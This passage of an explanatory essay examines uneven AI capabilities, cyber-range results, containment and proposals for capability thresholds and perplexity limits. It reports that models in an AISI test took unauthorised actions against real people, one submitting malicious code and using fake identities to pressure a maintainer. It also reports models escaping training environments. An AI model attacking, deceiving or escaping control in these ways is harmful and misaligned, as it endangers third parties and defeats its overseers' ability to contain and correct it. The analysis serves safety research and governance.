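This is a good reason not to feel safe after ruling out one scenario, but a long list of routes doesn't by itself make a catastrophe likely. Ten independent routes, each with a 0.1% chance of success, give a total chance of about 1%. The routes may also share a step. If most of them require the system to keep control of computers that people are trying to switch off, weakness at that step would block all of those routes.

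### How quickly one skill rose

Cyberattack is the crucial capability with the best recent measurements. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures it with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. Its first range, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it.

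Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that no model had completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later completed it. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave results for its hardest range, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

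| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI had spent five months building the Zero Energy range and that its chief executive had expected it to last much longer. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At $168 each, ten attempts would cost less than $2,000.

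The way failures compound over many steps may help explain such a sudden rise. The Last Ones has 32 steps. If a single failure ended the attempt, a model that succeeded at each step 90% of the time would complete all 32 steps 3% of the time. At 99% per step, it would complete them 72% of the time, and at 99.9%, 97% of the time. Models can often recover from a failed step, so these figures are too low, but they show that a long chain of steps can protect people well until a model becomes reliable at every step, and then quite suddenly stop protecting them.

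Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses that the model had its safeguards switched off, that no security team was watching, and that a setup error gave it a head start. The missing security team matters most here, because avoiding notice may be one of the models' weaker skills. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives average success rates on separate tests of several attack skills:

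| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

As a rough illustration, if these were the chances of three independent steps, the chance of completing the first two would rise from 80% to 100% between the models, but the chance of completing all three, including evasion, would rise only from 41% to 52%. A range with no defenders leaves out evasion, so it probably overstates the danger to an organisation with a good security team, though many organisations don't have one.

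Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra didn't succeed against fully hardened targets. That doesn't necessarily conflict with AISI's result, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and the two organisations tested different systems.

### The July incident

Events in 2026 gave some support to both arguments. In July AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. The models had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, in ten of the runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took the other 17. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs as affected.

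In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that nobody was harmed. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, so they hadn't broken out of their test environment.

The agent's weakness at one step protected people here, because it failed to persuade a person whose job included looking for bad code. But AISI was not very reassured, because the margin between failure and success was, it wrote, narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

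The incident also shows why treating attempts as independent is risky. Some agents reused accounts and other material that an earlier agent had left behind, so one agent's efforts helped the next. The last row in the table of invented chances shows the opposite effect, where failures led operators to shut the system down. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of noticing it, but the behaviour had begun up to three days earlier.

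Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later ran simulated versions of the test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar problems, though less prominently.

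So a model can be good at recognising harm and still be bad at avoiding it, which is another kind of unevenness. A developer who only questioned Mythos 5 about right and wrong might have missed the danger. Greater capability doesn't seem to remove the problem either. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

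### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed its work twice in 2026 because of containment failures. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the change to an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face and to early signs that Astra might have reached the company's highest level of cyber risk. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident.

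On 20 September, a research model escaped a restricted training environment and gained limited internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the mechanism for stopping it also failed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

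Most of these measures don't depend on the model being bad at something. If training computers have no connection to the internet, it matters less how good the model is at hacking. Such measures are a much better basis for containment than a gap in the model's skills, because the gap may close without anyone noticing. The 35-second limit, however, starts only when someone gives the order, and in AISI's incident, noticing the problem took far longer than stopping it.

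### Thresholds for each domain

If one strong skill can do the damage, an overall score is a poor measure for a developer who wants to tighten containment before a model becomes dangerous. Suppose a regulator averages scores in five domains and requires extra precautions when the average is above 70. One model scores 60 in every domain. Another scores 100 in cyberattack and 50 in the other four. Both average 60, so the regulator requires extra precautions for neither. In Gans's model, an average similarly hides where a system fails.

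GPT-6 Astra had a profile a little like the second model's. It was well ahead of the other models in offensive security, but noze's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that it came last among those compared on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of questions from many academic fields, and third on an index of coding agents.

Developers and governments therefore set separate capability thresholds for each domain. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The second condition is useful because it covers an attack from planning to execution, and separate tests of each skill can miss what a model achieves by combining them.

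A threshold also depends on a test that still distinguishes between models. noze reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the ExploitBench benchmark, but only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Someone who saw only one of these scores might think the model could exploit anything or might underestimate it, depending on which score they saw.

Tests can also go out of date before they are ready. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. At that rate, performance would grow by about 54% in the five months AISI took to build Zero Energy. A developer should therefore set its thresholds well below the level at which a skill becomes dangerous.

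Open-weight models need an even wider margin. AISI points out that people can remove such a model's safeguards and run copies on private systems, so a developer who discovers a dangerous skill after release can't withdraw the model.

The biggest weakness of domain thresholds is that somebody has to think of the domain first. A model could appear harmless on every cyberattack and biology test and still have a dangerous skill that nobody thought to test.

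### Whether one number can serve

A general measure might help with dangers nobody has thought of, and in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one. It is called perplexity and measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. For each word, take the probability p that the model gave to the word that actually came next:

loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

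If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its loss is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4. A perplexity of 4 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki's case for using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and wouldn't cross a limit until they got better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. This would be simpler than agreeing on dozens of tests, and it would slow progress in every domain that depends on pretraining, including those without a test.

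Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but objects that it doesn't reflect what models learn later, from reinforcement learning. 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, a Chinese column about the reply, gives some of Anthropic's figures for OpenAI's models:

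| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against any loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. It also summarises Anthropic's worry that, under a limit on pretraining, developers would try to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and could use the time to find better training methods.

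Caputo (2025) raised a similar problem with laws in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, arguing that rules for advanced AI mostly assumed that capability came from larger-scale pretraining, just as companies were turning to other methods.

Perplexity is also easy to manipulate. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Whenever a Z came next, the model would assign it zero probability and the loss would be infinite, so the model would pass any perplexity limit. They still think a limit would be useful, though less so than other ways of slowing development.

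In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov predicted the scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models on the Epoch Capabilities Index from their perplexity and release dates. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so Ivanov estimated that about 52% of the usual pace would continue under a limit, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

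If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. It would probably slow progress by less than that, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

Kaplan's objection is specific to perplexity, so a broader capability index would answer much of it, but no general index would answer the objection from unevenness. Even a perfect measure of overall ability can't show which abilities are far above a model's general level. A single number could still be useful for slowing progress in general, or for deciding when to run a full set of tests. It shouldn't be treated as sufficient evidence that a model is safe to release or to connect to the internet.

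### Using an uneven system for research

Unevenness might also be an opportunity. Suppose AI becomes superhuman at work that people or programs can check, such as proofs and software, but stays poor at strategy. Developers could use it to make computers more secure, or to prove that a containment program does what its designers intended. They would check every result, and the system would be unlikely to carry out a harmful plan that took months. Researchers could make a lot of progress on safety before anyone built a more dangerous system.

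Some evidence supports this profile. OpenAI's researchers criticised their agents' research judgement, and METR's staff found no use for the AI tests that models designed.

The best objection is that a system can do harm without being good at strategy. In the July incident, the agents' task was to retrieve a protected piece of data. A program can easily check whether an agent has the right data, but it can't determine from the answer whether the agent deceived anyone to get it. The agents needed persistence and technical skill, the same qualities that would make such a system useful for research.

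Developers could reduce this risk by choosing tasks that don't require access to the outside world. A system that writes proofs needs only a proof checker, and can work on a computer with no network connection. But much safety research requires judgment, such as deciding which dangers to study or whether a test measures what it is supposed to. An AI that is weak at strategy will probably be weak at these decisions too, so people would have to do most of this work.

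The arrangement might not last long either. Developers want agents that can manage long projects, so they have a strong commercial reason to remove the weakness that makes the arrangement safe. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, with AI contributing, could come as early as 2027. Developers would therefore have to keep measuring their systems' skill at strategy, which is slow to test and hard to score.
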